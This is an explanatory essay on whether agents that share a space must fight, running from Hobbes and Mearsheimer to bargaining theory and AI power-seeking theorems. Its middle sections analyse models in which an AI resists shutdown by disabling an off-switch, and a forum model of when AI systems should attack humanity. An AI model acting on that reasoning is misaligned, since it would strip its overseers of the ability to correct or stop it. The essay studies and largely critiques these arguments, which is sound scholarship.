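# Must intelligent agents that share one physical space fight for survival and power?

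## The claim, and what "inevitable" would have to mean

Political philosophers have long asked whether intelligent agents that share one physical space must fight each other for survival and power. Scholars of evolution, economics, international relations and artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the question. In this debate, an agent is anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. Examples include a person, a wolf, a government that acts as a single decision-maker, and an AI system that runs a warehouse.

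People who hold the strong form of the claim believe that such agents will sooner or later fight, and that any who cooperate before then are only waiting, armed, for the fight to start. Their opponents mostly grant that agents compete, but dispute that competition must lead to fighting. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because "fight" and "inevitable" each have several meanings, and the claim is far easier to defend under some meanings than others.

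### The argument step by step

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scarcity: space, matter and energy are finite, so what one agent uses, another cannot.
2. Common means: agents with almost any goal do better if they survive and hold resources (a thesis that writers on AI call instrumental convergence).
3. Anarchy: no authority stands above the agents and enforces their promises to one another.
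4. Uncertainty: no agent can be sure what another intends, or how strong it will be later.
5. Conclusion: therefore the agents fight, and their cooperation before then is only preparation.

Some of these premises are better supported than others. Scarcity is close to a fact of physics, but a finite supply causes conflict only when agents want more than there is. Two agents that each need 10 units from a supply of 100 have no conflict over it, so the argument relies on the common-means premise to explain why agents would want more. Anarchy depends on the setting. It describes great powers fairly well but hardly applies to two shopkeepers in a town with courts. Uncertainty comes in degrees, and the premise leaves open how much is needed for a fight.

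Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, bears on common means. Models of mistrust show how uncertainty can affect agents that would prefer peace, and experiments with people who have no one to enforce their agreements show how much damage anarchy does by itself. Bargaining theory bears directly on the conclusion, because its central question is why anyone fights when a deal would do less harm. Evolutionary models connect scarcity to the conclusion by showing when natural selection favors fighters. Simulated worlds in which AI agents can starve, share or attack combine scarcity with anarchy, while experiments that give AI agents rival goals test whether opposed aims are enough to start a fight. The record of animals, human societies, states and working AI systems bears mainly on the conclusion, because in real life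 all four premises vary together and nobody can change one while holding the other three fixed.

### A shared site, and some game theory

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a site that yields 100 units of energy. Each could use all 100, and nobody else is there to enforce a division.

Game theorists would call this a game, which is any situation where an agent's outcome depends on others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent in it.

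If the only open question is how to divide the 100 units, every unit A gains is one B loses, and the game is zero-sum. But suppose a fight would wreck equipment and leave the site with only 80 units. A and B still disagree about who gets what, but they now share an interest in keeping the other 20, because for any division of 80 units there is a division of 100 that gives both of them more. Their situation is now mixed-motive, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Scarcity therefore guarantees a conflict over the division without making the whole relationship zero-sum, and anyone who infers a zero-sum relationship from scarcity alone has assumed most of what they set out to prove.

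The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, and never meet again. Each can cooperate by keeping to an agreed half of the energy, or defect by seizing as much as possible. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The payoffs represent the agents' preferences, not units of energy.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
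| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and neither agent needs to be malicious or confused to reach it.

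The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for robbing a cooperative partner falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because each agent has put a good lock on its own half, A's best reply to a cooperating B is to cooperate. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one too. The result also depends on A and B meeting only once, whereas neighbours usually meet repeatedly. The four premises don't determine which of these games A and B are playing.

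### What counts as a fight

In its mildest sense, "fight" means competition, in which A and B want the same limited thing, so a gain for one can reduce the other's share. They might compete by being quicker or more efficient, without ever touching each other. In a stronger sense, it means costly conflict, where the agents spend or destroy something to settle who gets what, and so end up worse off than under some agreement they could have made. In the strongest sense, A eliminates or subjugates B and then runs the whole site.

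None of these leads automatically to the next. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, describes a lasting state in which AI systems with different goals each hold part of the power over the world and none can destroy or control the others. By definition, this is competition without elimination, and Wu argues that it is a real possibility, though it need not last forever. Elimination can also happen with little fighting, if one side is so much stronger that the other gives in at once.

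The armed waiting described in the claim could be hedging. An agent hedges when it gives something up while cooperating so that it is protected if its partner turns hostile. A household that locks its door at night hedges against its neighbours without planning to rob them. Evidence that agents hedge is therefore weak evidence that they intend to fight, and no evidence that their cooperation is a pretence.

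### How strong is "inevitable"?

On the strongest reading, "inevitable" means that the agents fight in every equilibrium, or stable arrangement, they could reach. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma fits this reading if defecting means attacking. But a single peaceful equilibrium in a game that satisfies all four premises would refute the claim as a general law.

On a more modest reading, "inevitable" means that conflict may be unlikely in any given year but is almost certain in the long run. If the chance of war is 1 percent every year, independently of the years before, the chance of avoiding war for a century is about 37 percent, and for five centuries it is below 1 percent. To show that war must come, this argument needs a further premise, that the yearly risk stays above some floor. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves each year, the chance that war ever comes is less than 2 percent.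 The argument therefore depends on whether the agents can keep reducing the danger, which the four premises don't cover.

The weakest reading is that conflict is the default, meaning that it happens unless something prevents it, such as a court, a balance of strength, or the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. This reading is consistent with centuries of peace, because it claims only that peace depends on such safeguards. It gives no reason to expect a fight where a safeguard is working.

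### Hobbes

The classic source for the claim is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that men are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has some hope of getting what he wants, and nobody is safe. When two men want a thing that they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes men attack for gain, diffidence (his word for mistrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, even over a word or a smile.

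Hobbes's argument depends mostly on mistrust. He allows that many men would be content with modest holdings, but a few take pleasure in conquest and grow stronger by it, and a man who only defends himself will not hold out against them for long. His most reasonable protection is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering others by force or trickery until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Moderate men end up behaving like conquerors because they cannot tell who the conquerors are. Glory, by contrast, has no counterpart in the modern argument, which is supposed to apply even to agents without pride.

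Hobbes defines war more broadly than usual. He counts as war the whole period in which the will to fight is known and nobody has assurance to the contrary, just as bad weather is an inclination to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. Kings who keep guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries are in "a posture of war" even while nobody fires. On this definition, anarchy and mistrust already amount to war, so the statement that cooperation is armed waiting is true by definition and doesn't help predict how often anyone will shoot. Hobbes himself remarks that the hostile posture of kings, because it protects their subjects' industry, does not bring the misery that individuals suffer when they live without law.

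Hobbes also does not think the condition is permanent. Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline men to peace, and reason suggests that each give up his claim to everything, provided that the others do the same. Because men easily break their word, they need a common power to make them fear the consequences of breaking the agreement. His argument is therefore about what happens by default, without a common power. He even says he believes the war of all against all never prevailed over the whole world.

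### Malthus and Darwin

The biological version of the claim rests on arithmetic. Thomas Malthus, an English economist and clergyman, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that an unchecked population multiplies by a constant factor in each period, while its food supply grows only by a constant amount. Something must therefore limit the population. Malthus pointed chiefly to checks other than fighting: famine, disease and, for human beings, the decision to have fewer children.

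Charles Darwin extended the reasoning to every living thing. More individuals are born than can survive, so there must be a struggle for existence, and natural selection works on its results. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin warns that he uses the phrase in a "large and metaphorical sense" that includes the dependence of one being on another and success in leaving offspring. Two dogs in a famine literally struggle over which of them will eat. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought. Mistletoe struggles with other fruiting plants by tempting birds to eat its berries and scatter its seeds, so the plants compete by being useful to the birds. Darwin's argument strongly supports scarcity and competition, but it gives much less support to costly conflict, since of his examples only the dogs are in a position to hurt each other.

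### Mearsheimer

The most developed modern version is offensive realism, a theory about states by John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. *Can China Rise Peacefully?* sets out its five assumptions: states are the main actors and have no authority above them; all have some capacity to attack; none can be certain of another's intentions, least of all its future ones; each ranks survival first, because a state that does not survive can pursue nothing else; and they are reasonably good at choosing strategies that help them survive.

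Together, these assumptions produce fear. A state in danger can't count on anyone to rescue it, so it must protect itself, and the stronger it is relative to its neighbours, the safer it is. Great powers therefore look for chances to shift the balance of power in their favour. The best position any of them can reach is to dominate its own region while no other power dominates another. Mearsheimer thinks no state can dominate the whole globe, partly because it is hard to project armies across oceans and partly because nationalism makes hostile countries hard to rule. So even in his theory, geography limits how far the struggle goes.

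Mearsheimer's conclusion is more guarded than its reputation. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) says that great powers do cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though always "in the shadow of security competition". He also says that wars between great powers are unlikely, because industry and nationalism have made them so deadly. In his view, the competition and the possibility of war never go away, partly because of the security dilemma, in which a state's steps for its own safety alarm its rivals. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026), a follow-up article, covers 226 years of this competition. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, followed by a Cold War in which the two superpowers competed intensely but never fought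 each other directly. The competition continued even when the great powers were not at war, which is a good reason to distinguish competition from war.

Other scholars read the theory as making a stronger prediction. According to Craig (2025), no argument is more basic to structural realism, the wider school to which Mearsheimer belongs, than the claim that under anarchy a war among the major powers will someday occur. This reading of "inevitable" relies on time, and it is compatible with Mearsheimer's "unlikely" only if the yearly risk of war never fades away.

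By Mearsheimer's definition, a state survives only if it keeps its territory, population and resources and continues to run its own affairs at home and abroad. Losing a province therefore counts as a threat to survival. This definition may well describe how governments think, but it makes struggles for survival far more common than they would be if survival meant only continuing to exist.

The step from fear to the pursuit of dominance is also open to challenge. In his review essay *Mearsheimer's World*, Glenn Snyder praised the theory as a major advance but judged its pessimism not fully justified, partly because the theory leaves out so much else that states do. The logic also has a gap, because trying to become the dominant power is dangerous even if being one is safe. By Mearsheimer's own count, the United States succeeded, while Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, imperial Japan,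 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union failed. Leaders who put survival first might take that record as a reason not to try.

### A battle royale among AI systems

In online debate about AI risk, one writer has taken the argument to its extreme and predicted a "battle royale" among AI systems. The prediction assumes that most advanced AI systems will single-mindedly maximise some fixed goal, an assumption the writer does not fully endorse. A system maximising paperclips and another maximising pencils cannot both convert the universe to their purposes, so each is a mortal threat to the other. Successive versions of one system would also threaten each other if an update changed the goal even slightly.

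A simple model then determines when a system should attack. Let P be a system's chance of overpowering humanity if it attacks now, and N the number of equally matched AI contenders. Its chance of winning overall is P divided by N. Both P and N grow with time. If P grows faster than N, the system should wait. If P doubles in a year while N triples, its chance falls by a third, so it should attack at once even when the odds are one in a hundred, which makes weak systems the most reckless in this model.

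The writer doubts that alliances among such systems would last, and supports this with a payoff table for two of them. If both wait and build up strength, each scores 50. If one strikes first, it scores 51 and its victim 10, and if both strike, each scores 20. These numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, so both strike. But the result depends on the one-point difference between 50 and 51. If a first strike scored 49 instead of 51, waiting would be the best reply to waiting. The numbers are only illustrative, and nothing in the argument shows that the real payoffs would favor striking first.

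A reader replied that the systems could merge their goals in proportion to their power. One that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue might settle on purple, or on 70 percent red and 30 percent blue. At the shared site, a stronger A would get perhaps 70 units and B would get 30. The goals remain incompatible, in that neither agent gets everything it wants, but neither has to die. The reader doesn't dispute that resources are scarce or that the agents need the same means, only that they must therefore fight.

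Another reader objected that two superpowers cannot simply sign a contract for world peace, and that each AI would go on scheming for the other's share. Separately, a reader asked whether hidden information and deals that one side will later want to break are very common causes of conflict. Someone answered that they are fairly common today, but only because humans can lie about anything, whereas AI systems might be able to show each other their specifications and prove what they believe. That would remove much of the uncertainty, but enforcement would remain a problem. Even if A can learn what B wants today by inspecting it, the inspection does not bind the version of B that replaces it next month, and by the writer's own account a new version can have a new goal. A merger of goals would have to survive updates on both sides, or else give control of the site to a new system in a way that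 neither A nor B could later reverse.

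## Decision theory: does every capable agent seek survival and power?

Decision theory can test the common-means premise, that agents with almost any goal do better if they survive and hold resources. An influential early version appears in *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2007). He argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a machine built only to make paperclips has a reason to protect itself, because the world will contain fewer paperclips if it is destroyed. It has the same reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, and to collect steel and electricity. This reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

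The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argues that certain means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also holds that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If his thesis is right, an observer could still predict some of the agent's intermediate goals without knowing its final one. Most of the later dispute is about whether the usefulness of these means makes agents likely to pursue them.

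### What Turner and colleagues proved

For years the argument was largely informal, and critics could dismiss it as projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They use Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function scores each state by how well it serves the agent's goal. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

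"Power" in this setting means the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, Turner and colleagues imagine many possible reward functions and ask how well an agent starting from s could do, on average, if it acted optimally for each:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy, R(s) is the reward of the present state, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in forever gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

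"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They count one action as better than another for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, the first action is better in at least as many shuffles as the second. Suppose a patient agent must end up in one of three states, "off", "room 1" or "room 2", and the rewards are 3, 1 and 0. The numbers can be assigned in six ways, and only two of them give the 3 to "off", so the agent should stay on in the other four. If there were 99 rooms and all the rewards differed, it should stay on in 99 percent of cases.

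The main theorem generalises this example to agents so patient that only their long-run average reward matters. Suppose such an agent faces an irreversible choice between two paths. If the long-run outcomes on one path include a relabelled copy of all those on the other, plus at least one more, then that path is optimal for most reward functions. A switched-off machine usually has a single outcome, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one frozen screen while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

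The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom see everything that matters. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. A count of shuffles also isn't a probability, because designers choose rewards on purpose, and Turner and colleagues note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice.

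Even within the model, more power is not always worth getting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from an airport than from a bus stop, but the bus stop is more useful to someone going to the next village.

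The most important gap in the argument that agents must fight is that the theorem has only one decision-maker, with any other agents included as part of its environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower anyone else.

### A model with an off-switch

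*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) adds a second party by modeling an AI and the humans who can switch it off. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The AI earns a reward r at every step. While it cooperates, humans switch it off for good with probability p at each step, after which it earns nothing. It can instead confront them, for example by disabling the switch. Confrontation subtracts a one-time amount C from the AI's reward, always succeeds, and permanently prevents anyone from switching the AI off.

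If the AI cooperates, its chance of still running after t steps is (1 − p) multiplied by itself t times, and discounting shrinks the reward at that step by γ multiplied by itself t times. The sum over all steps is

value of cooperating = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the AI confronts at once, it gives up the first step's reward and pays C, but then earns r at every later step:

value of confronting = γr/(1 − γ) − C.

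With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25r and confronting is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore does better by confronting whenever C is less than 48.75r, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. Less patient agents tolerate a higher risk of shutdown. At γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, the AI would confront only if C were below about 3.74r. At γ = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, it would not confront even if C were zero, because it values future reward too little for avoiding shutdown to make up for the one step of reward it would lose.

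The AI's incentive to fight comes entirely from the threat of shutdown. If p is zero, the patient AI gets 100r by cooperating and at most 99r by confronting, so it has no reason to fight however much it values the future. Saklakov treats p as fixed, although in practice people choose it, partly according to how much they fear the machine. He also relies on Turner and colleagues for the claim that avoiding shutdown is optimal for almost all reward functions, but they show this only for "most" reward functions in a weaker sense, as the two-room example shows.

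Saklakov then lets the humans choose as well. They can trust the AI or strike first, while it can cooperate or confront them. If confronting people who trust it is worth at least as much to the AI as cooperating, the humans can work this out and strike first, and the AI, expecting that, gains nothing by holding back. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists in this case. If confronting them would leave the AI worse off than cooperating, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

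Saklakov's informal proof works when the AI would strictly gain by fighting. If the AI is indifferent between fighting and peace, the result depends on his assumption that it might attack anyway. Under the usual definition of an equilibrium, an AI that gains nothing by switching to an attack may stay peaceful, and humans who expect it to stay peaceful should trust it. Saklakov also conjectures that if even one of several AI systems would lose nothing by seizing power, every equilibrium involves some conflict, but he leaves the formal analysis to future work.

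### What if the confrontation can fail?

Saklakov's result depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. He does not calculate what happens without it, but the calculation is easy with his formulas. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, a confrontation that carries no penalty is worth 99r multiplied by its chance of success. This is less than the 50.25r from cooperating if the chance is below about 51 percent, so an AI with even odds should keep cooperating. If the attempt carries a penalty of 10r whether or not it succeeds, the AI needs a chance of about 61 percent to justify attacking.

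Gains from trade also weaken the case for confrontation. Suppose the AI gets 20 percent more reward per step by working with people than it could alone, because they repair its hardware or supply things it cannot make. Cooperating is then worth 60.3r, and the most reward the AI should give up for a certain victory falls from 48.75r to 38.7r. The table extends this arithmetic, which again is not Saklakov's, to other levels of risk. It gives the chance of success above which confrontation is better for the AI than cooperation, assuming that the confrontation itself uses up no reward and that γ is 0.99 throughout.

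| Risk of shutdown per step | No gains from trade | Cooperating earns 20 percent more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | never pays |
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | never pays |
| 1 percent | 51 percent | 61 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 11 percent |

When the threat is mild, a modest gain from trade removes the incentive to fight altogether. At a 1 percent risk, the gain would have to be about 97 percent to make even a certain victory without losses unattractive. At a 10 percent risk, trade hardly matters, because the AI expects to lose everything soon and should fight even at poor odds. Experiments in simulated worlds can test whether actual AI agents turn on others when they face death.

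People who see cooperation as armed waiting can fairly object that Saklakov fixes the odds of victory and the losses from fighting. He notes that the analysis becomes more complicated if waiting improves the odds or reduces the losses. An AI with a 40 percent chance of winning today and a 90 percent chance next year has a reason to cooperate now and attack later. But the gains from trade may also grow in the meantime, and people who see the attack coming may raise or lower the risk of shutdown. Armed waiting is therefore possible in the model under some assumptions about growth, but the model gives no reason to think those assumptions are more likely than others.

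### Is what is useful also worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would help them achieve their goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the agent must give up, how likely the attempt is to fail, and what else the agent could do. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

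Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, a slight bias can appear towards acts that leave less to chance. In one example, the agent has about a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of choosing each of the three acts. In decisions with several stages, he also finds a bias towards keeping the agent's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or gathering resources as such.

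Gallow's conclusions differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because the two accounts let agents care about different things. Turner and colleagues assign rewards only to states, so an agent has no preference about how it reaches a state, unless the states record the route. Gallow argues that a realistic agent may also care about its own actions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike taking time off to seize more computers. If agents can have such preferences, the number of outcomes an act leaves open is a weaker predictor of whether an agent will choose it.

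Even the claim that a rational agent will try to keep its current goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent need not treat every attempt to change its goals as an attack, which would remove one of the reasons for fighting in Omohundro's argument.

Tarsney (2025) answers some of this scepticism in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes or probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers an agent everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, since a living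 agent could roughly reproduce the effects of being dead by doing nothing. Tarsney's only assumption about which outcomes the agent values is that it isn't indifferent between all of them.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict, in every such case, what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first kind lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first kind, because it can rule the disaster out, while the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second kind, which gives that outcome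 a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. Neither kind of control is simply more powerful, so an observer needs to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Such a chance would tempt most agents, unless they were already well off or had to give up a great deal to take it. Where many agents hold power and none can hope for nearly all of it, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of rather little help in predicting how they will behave. Agents that share one space are often in this position, so the thesis is most informative when one of them could dominate the rest.

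In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical. He points out that agents could be likely to seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few rob banks for it, because they also care about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent could resist shutdown without having wanted to take over. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows that agents would seek power on that scale.

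Thorstad also uses the same counting method to argue against the prediction that agents avoid shutdown. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the earlier example, a Dreamland of 98 states next to two rooms would be the best place to go in 98 percent of shuffles. If counting states predicts behaviour, designers could make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would ignore the number of states because they are all much the same, then counting states is not a reliable guide to behaviour, and the prediction about shutdown loses its support.

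Finally, Thorstad objects that shuffling goals reveals little about any actual agent. Someone who would help an old woman across the street, and would never rob her, was not close to having the opposite values. Adding more crimes to the list of things he could do multiplies the shuffles that favor crime without making him more dangerous. Thorstad expects something similar of AI systems that have learned a good deal about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about power-seeking, because a system has nothing to lose by refusing in a hypothetical, and it may act differently over a long task in which the harmful shortcut works.

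Tarsney explains why some researchers think a default tendency to seek power is a real danger. They argue that if most goals would lead an agent to seek power, and giving an agent the right values is hard, then nobody should be extremely confident before release that a particular system won't seek it. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument and is unsure how much weight it deserves. He also doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. He does say that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Such a chance is a reason for precaution, but it doesn't show that power-seeking is inevitable, and Tarsney allows that future agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

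### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Another reply is that even if agents seek power, they can still coexist, as often happens in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to keep them, since bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish occasionally hurt each other but mostly keep apart. People mostly ignore plankton. On this view, mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference are much more common than conquest, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise between humans and powerful AI systems.

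According to this argument, greater ability does not clearly make violence more or less likely, because it makes both peaceful and violent options easier. A diver with a device that kills every jellyfish for miles may also have one that keeps them away. An AI short of electricity could seize the power grid, but it could also invent a better way to generate power, or share the grid to avoid a long struggle.

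The examples show that a large difference in strength need not end in destruction. As a forecast, however, the argument has much the same weakness as the theorem about shuffled rewards, because it counts cases without showing that they are equally relevant. Most pairs of species never want the same thing, so their peace is weak evidence about two agents that both need the same energy. Indifference can also destroy the weaker side, as it did many rainforest species when people used the land for something else. This threatens the weaker side's survival, but it doesn't support the claim that the two sides must fight.

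### From wanting resources to fighting for them

Even when agents want power, one can gain it without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another names. Each has complete power over the order without taking it from anyone. But when agents want different things and won't defer, he thinks one agent's power must come at least partly at the others' expense, because it can be sure of getting its way only if they can't stop it. He leaves open how often this gives an agent a reason to disempower the rest.

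Suppose A and B each hold 50 units of energy at the shared site from earlier. Decision theory gives a fairly strong reason to expect that A would take more if it could do so without risk or loss, provided that its goal can use more. But a fight would leave only 80 units for the winner. If A values every unit equally and would have nothing after losing, attacking is better than keeping its 50 units only if its chance of winning is above 62.5 percent. A needs even better odds if extra units matter less to it than the first ones, as they do to any agent that mainly needs enough energy to keep running. A and B can't both have odds that good, so if both judge their strength correctly, at most one of them has a reason to attack. The other could then offer it more than half of the energy to stay peaceful. Bargaining theory covers why such an offer might fail.

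## Bargaining theory: why fight when a deal would cost less?

Fighting wastes part of the prize, so rational agents should prefer to settle, which makes any fight between them puzzling. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation of a war must show what stopped the two sides from settling. He writes about states with rational leaders, but his reasoning applies to any agents that can weigh a deal against a fight.

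### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are negotiating over the 100 units of energy at their shared site. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole site, and each side would lose 10 units fighting. On average, A would end up with 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units and B with 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore do better than by fighting under any split that gives A more than 50 units and less than 70. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

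More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the two sides' losses as fractions of the prize. The range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the total loss from fighting, here 20 units, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. A change in relative strength moves the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 90 units, and B would still rather accept its small share than fight.

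Fearon's result needs three assumptions. Both agents know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they can't be sure what it is. They can divide the prize as finely as they like. And neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, so each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception.

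Scarcity, common means and anarchy are all present in this example, yet A and B both gain by settling. Fearon makes the same point against structural realists such as Mearsheimer. Anarchy explains why nobody prevents a war, but not why anyone would choose one when a deal would leave both sides better off. Anyone who argues that agents must fight therefore has to explain what blocks the deal.

### Secrets and bluffs

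Two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. A then wants at least 50 units and B at least 60, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. But rational agents with different estimates should suspect that each knows something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon therefore asks what stops them from sharing it.

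Fearon's answer is that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to bluff. Suppose A and B agree on the odds, but A doesn't know whether B would lose 10 units or 30 in a fight. A makes a single demand, and B must accept it or fight. A tough B, which would lose 10, accepts demands of up to 70 units, while a vulnerable B, which would lose 30, accepts up to 90. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A expects 50 units from a fight and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is vulnerable, it can expect 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 units by demanding 90. A therefore does better on average with the bigger demand, despite a 30 percent risk of a fight. These numbers are only an illustration, but Fearon proves that under broad conditions the best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own losses are small enough.

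A can't find out whether B is tough by asking, because a vulnerable B would also claim to be tough. To be believed, a tough B has to do something a vulnerable B would avoid, such as mobilising an army, and that can itself start a war.

Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own largely untested army. Fearon thinks Japan might have shared this knowledge if that could have won concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japan's troops, and revealing the war plan could have ruined it.

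Secrets probably explain only some wars. If hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes have lowered their estimate of their own chances when their opponents refused to back down. Fearon knows of no clear case of this, and he concedes that ordinary errors of judgment may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

Long wars are also hard to explain by what the two sides don't know about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although fighters usually know each other's abilities well after a few years. Britain also moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. Powell concludes that some agents would fight even if they knew everything about each other.

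### Promises that the stronger side will not keep

Such a war can happen when a deal requires a promise that one side will later have reason to break. Suppose the site yields 100 units in each of two periods, and whoever wins a fight keeps the site from then on. B would win now with probability 0.8. But A is growing, and by the second period B's chance will be 0.2. Each side still loses 10 units by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units.

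If B stays peaceful, it can get at most all 100 units in the first period. In the second, A could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units from a fight, so it won't settle for less, and B gets at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 units to B, less than it expects from attacking, so B attacks.

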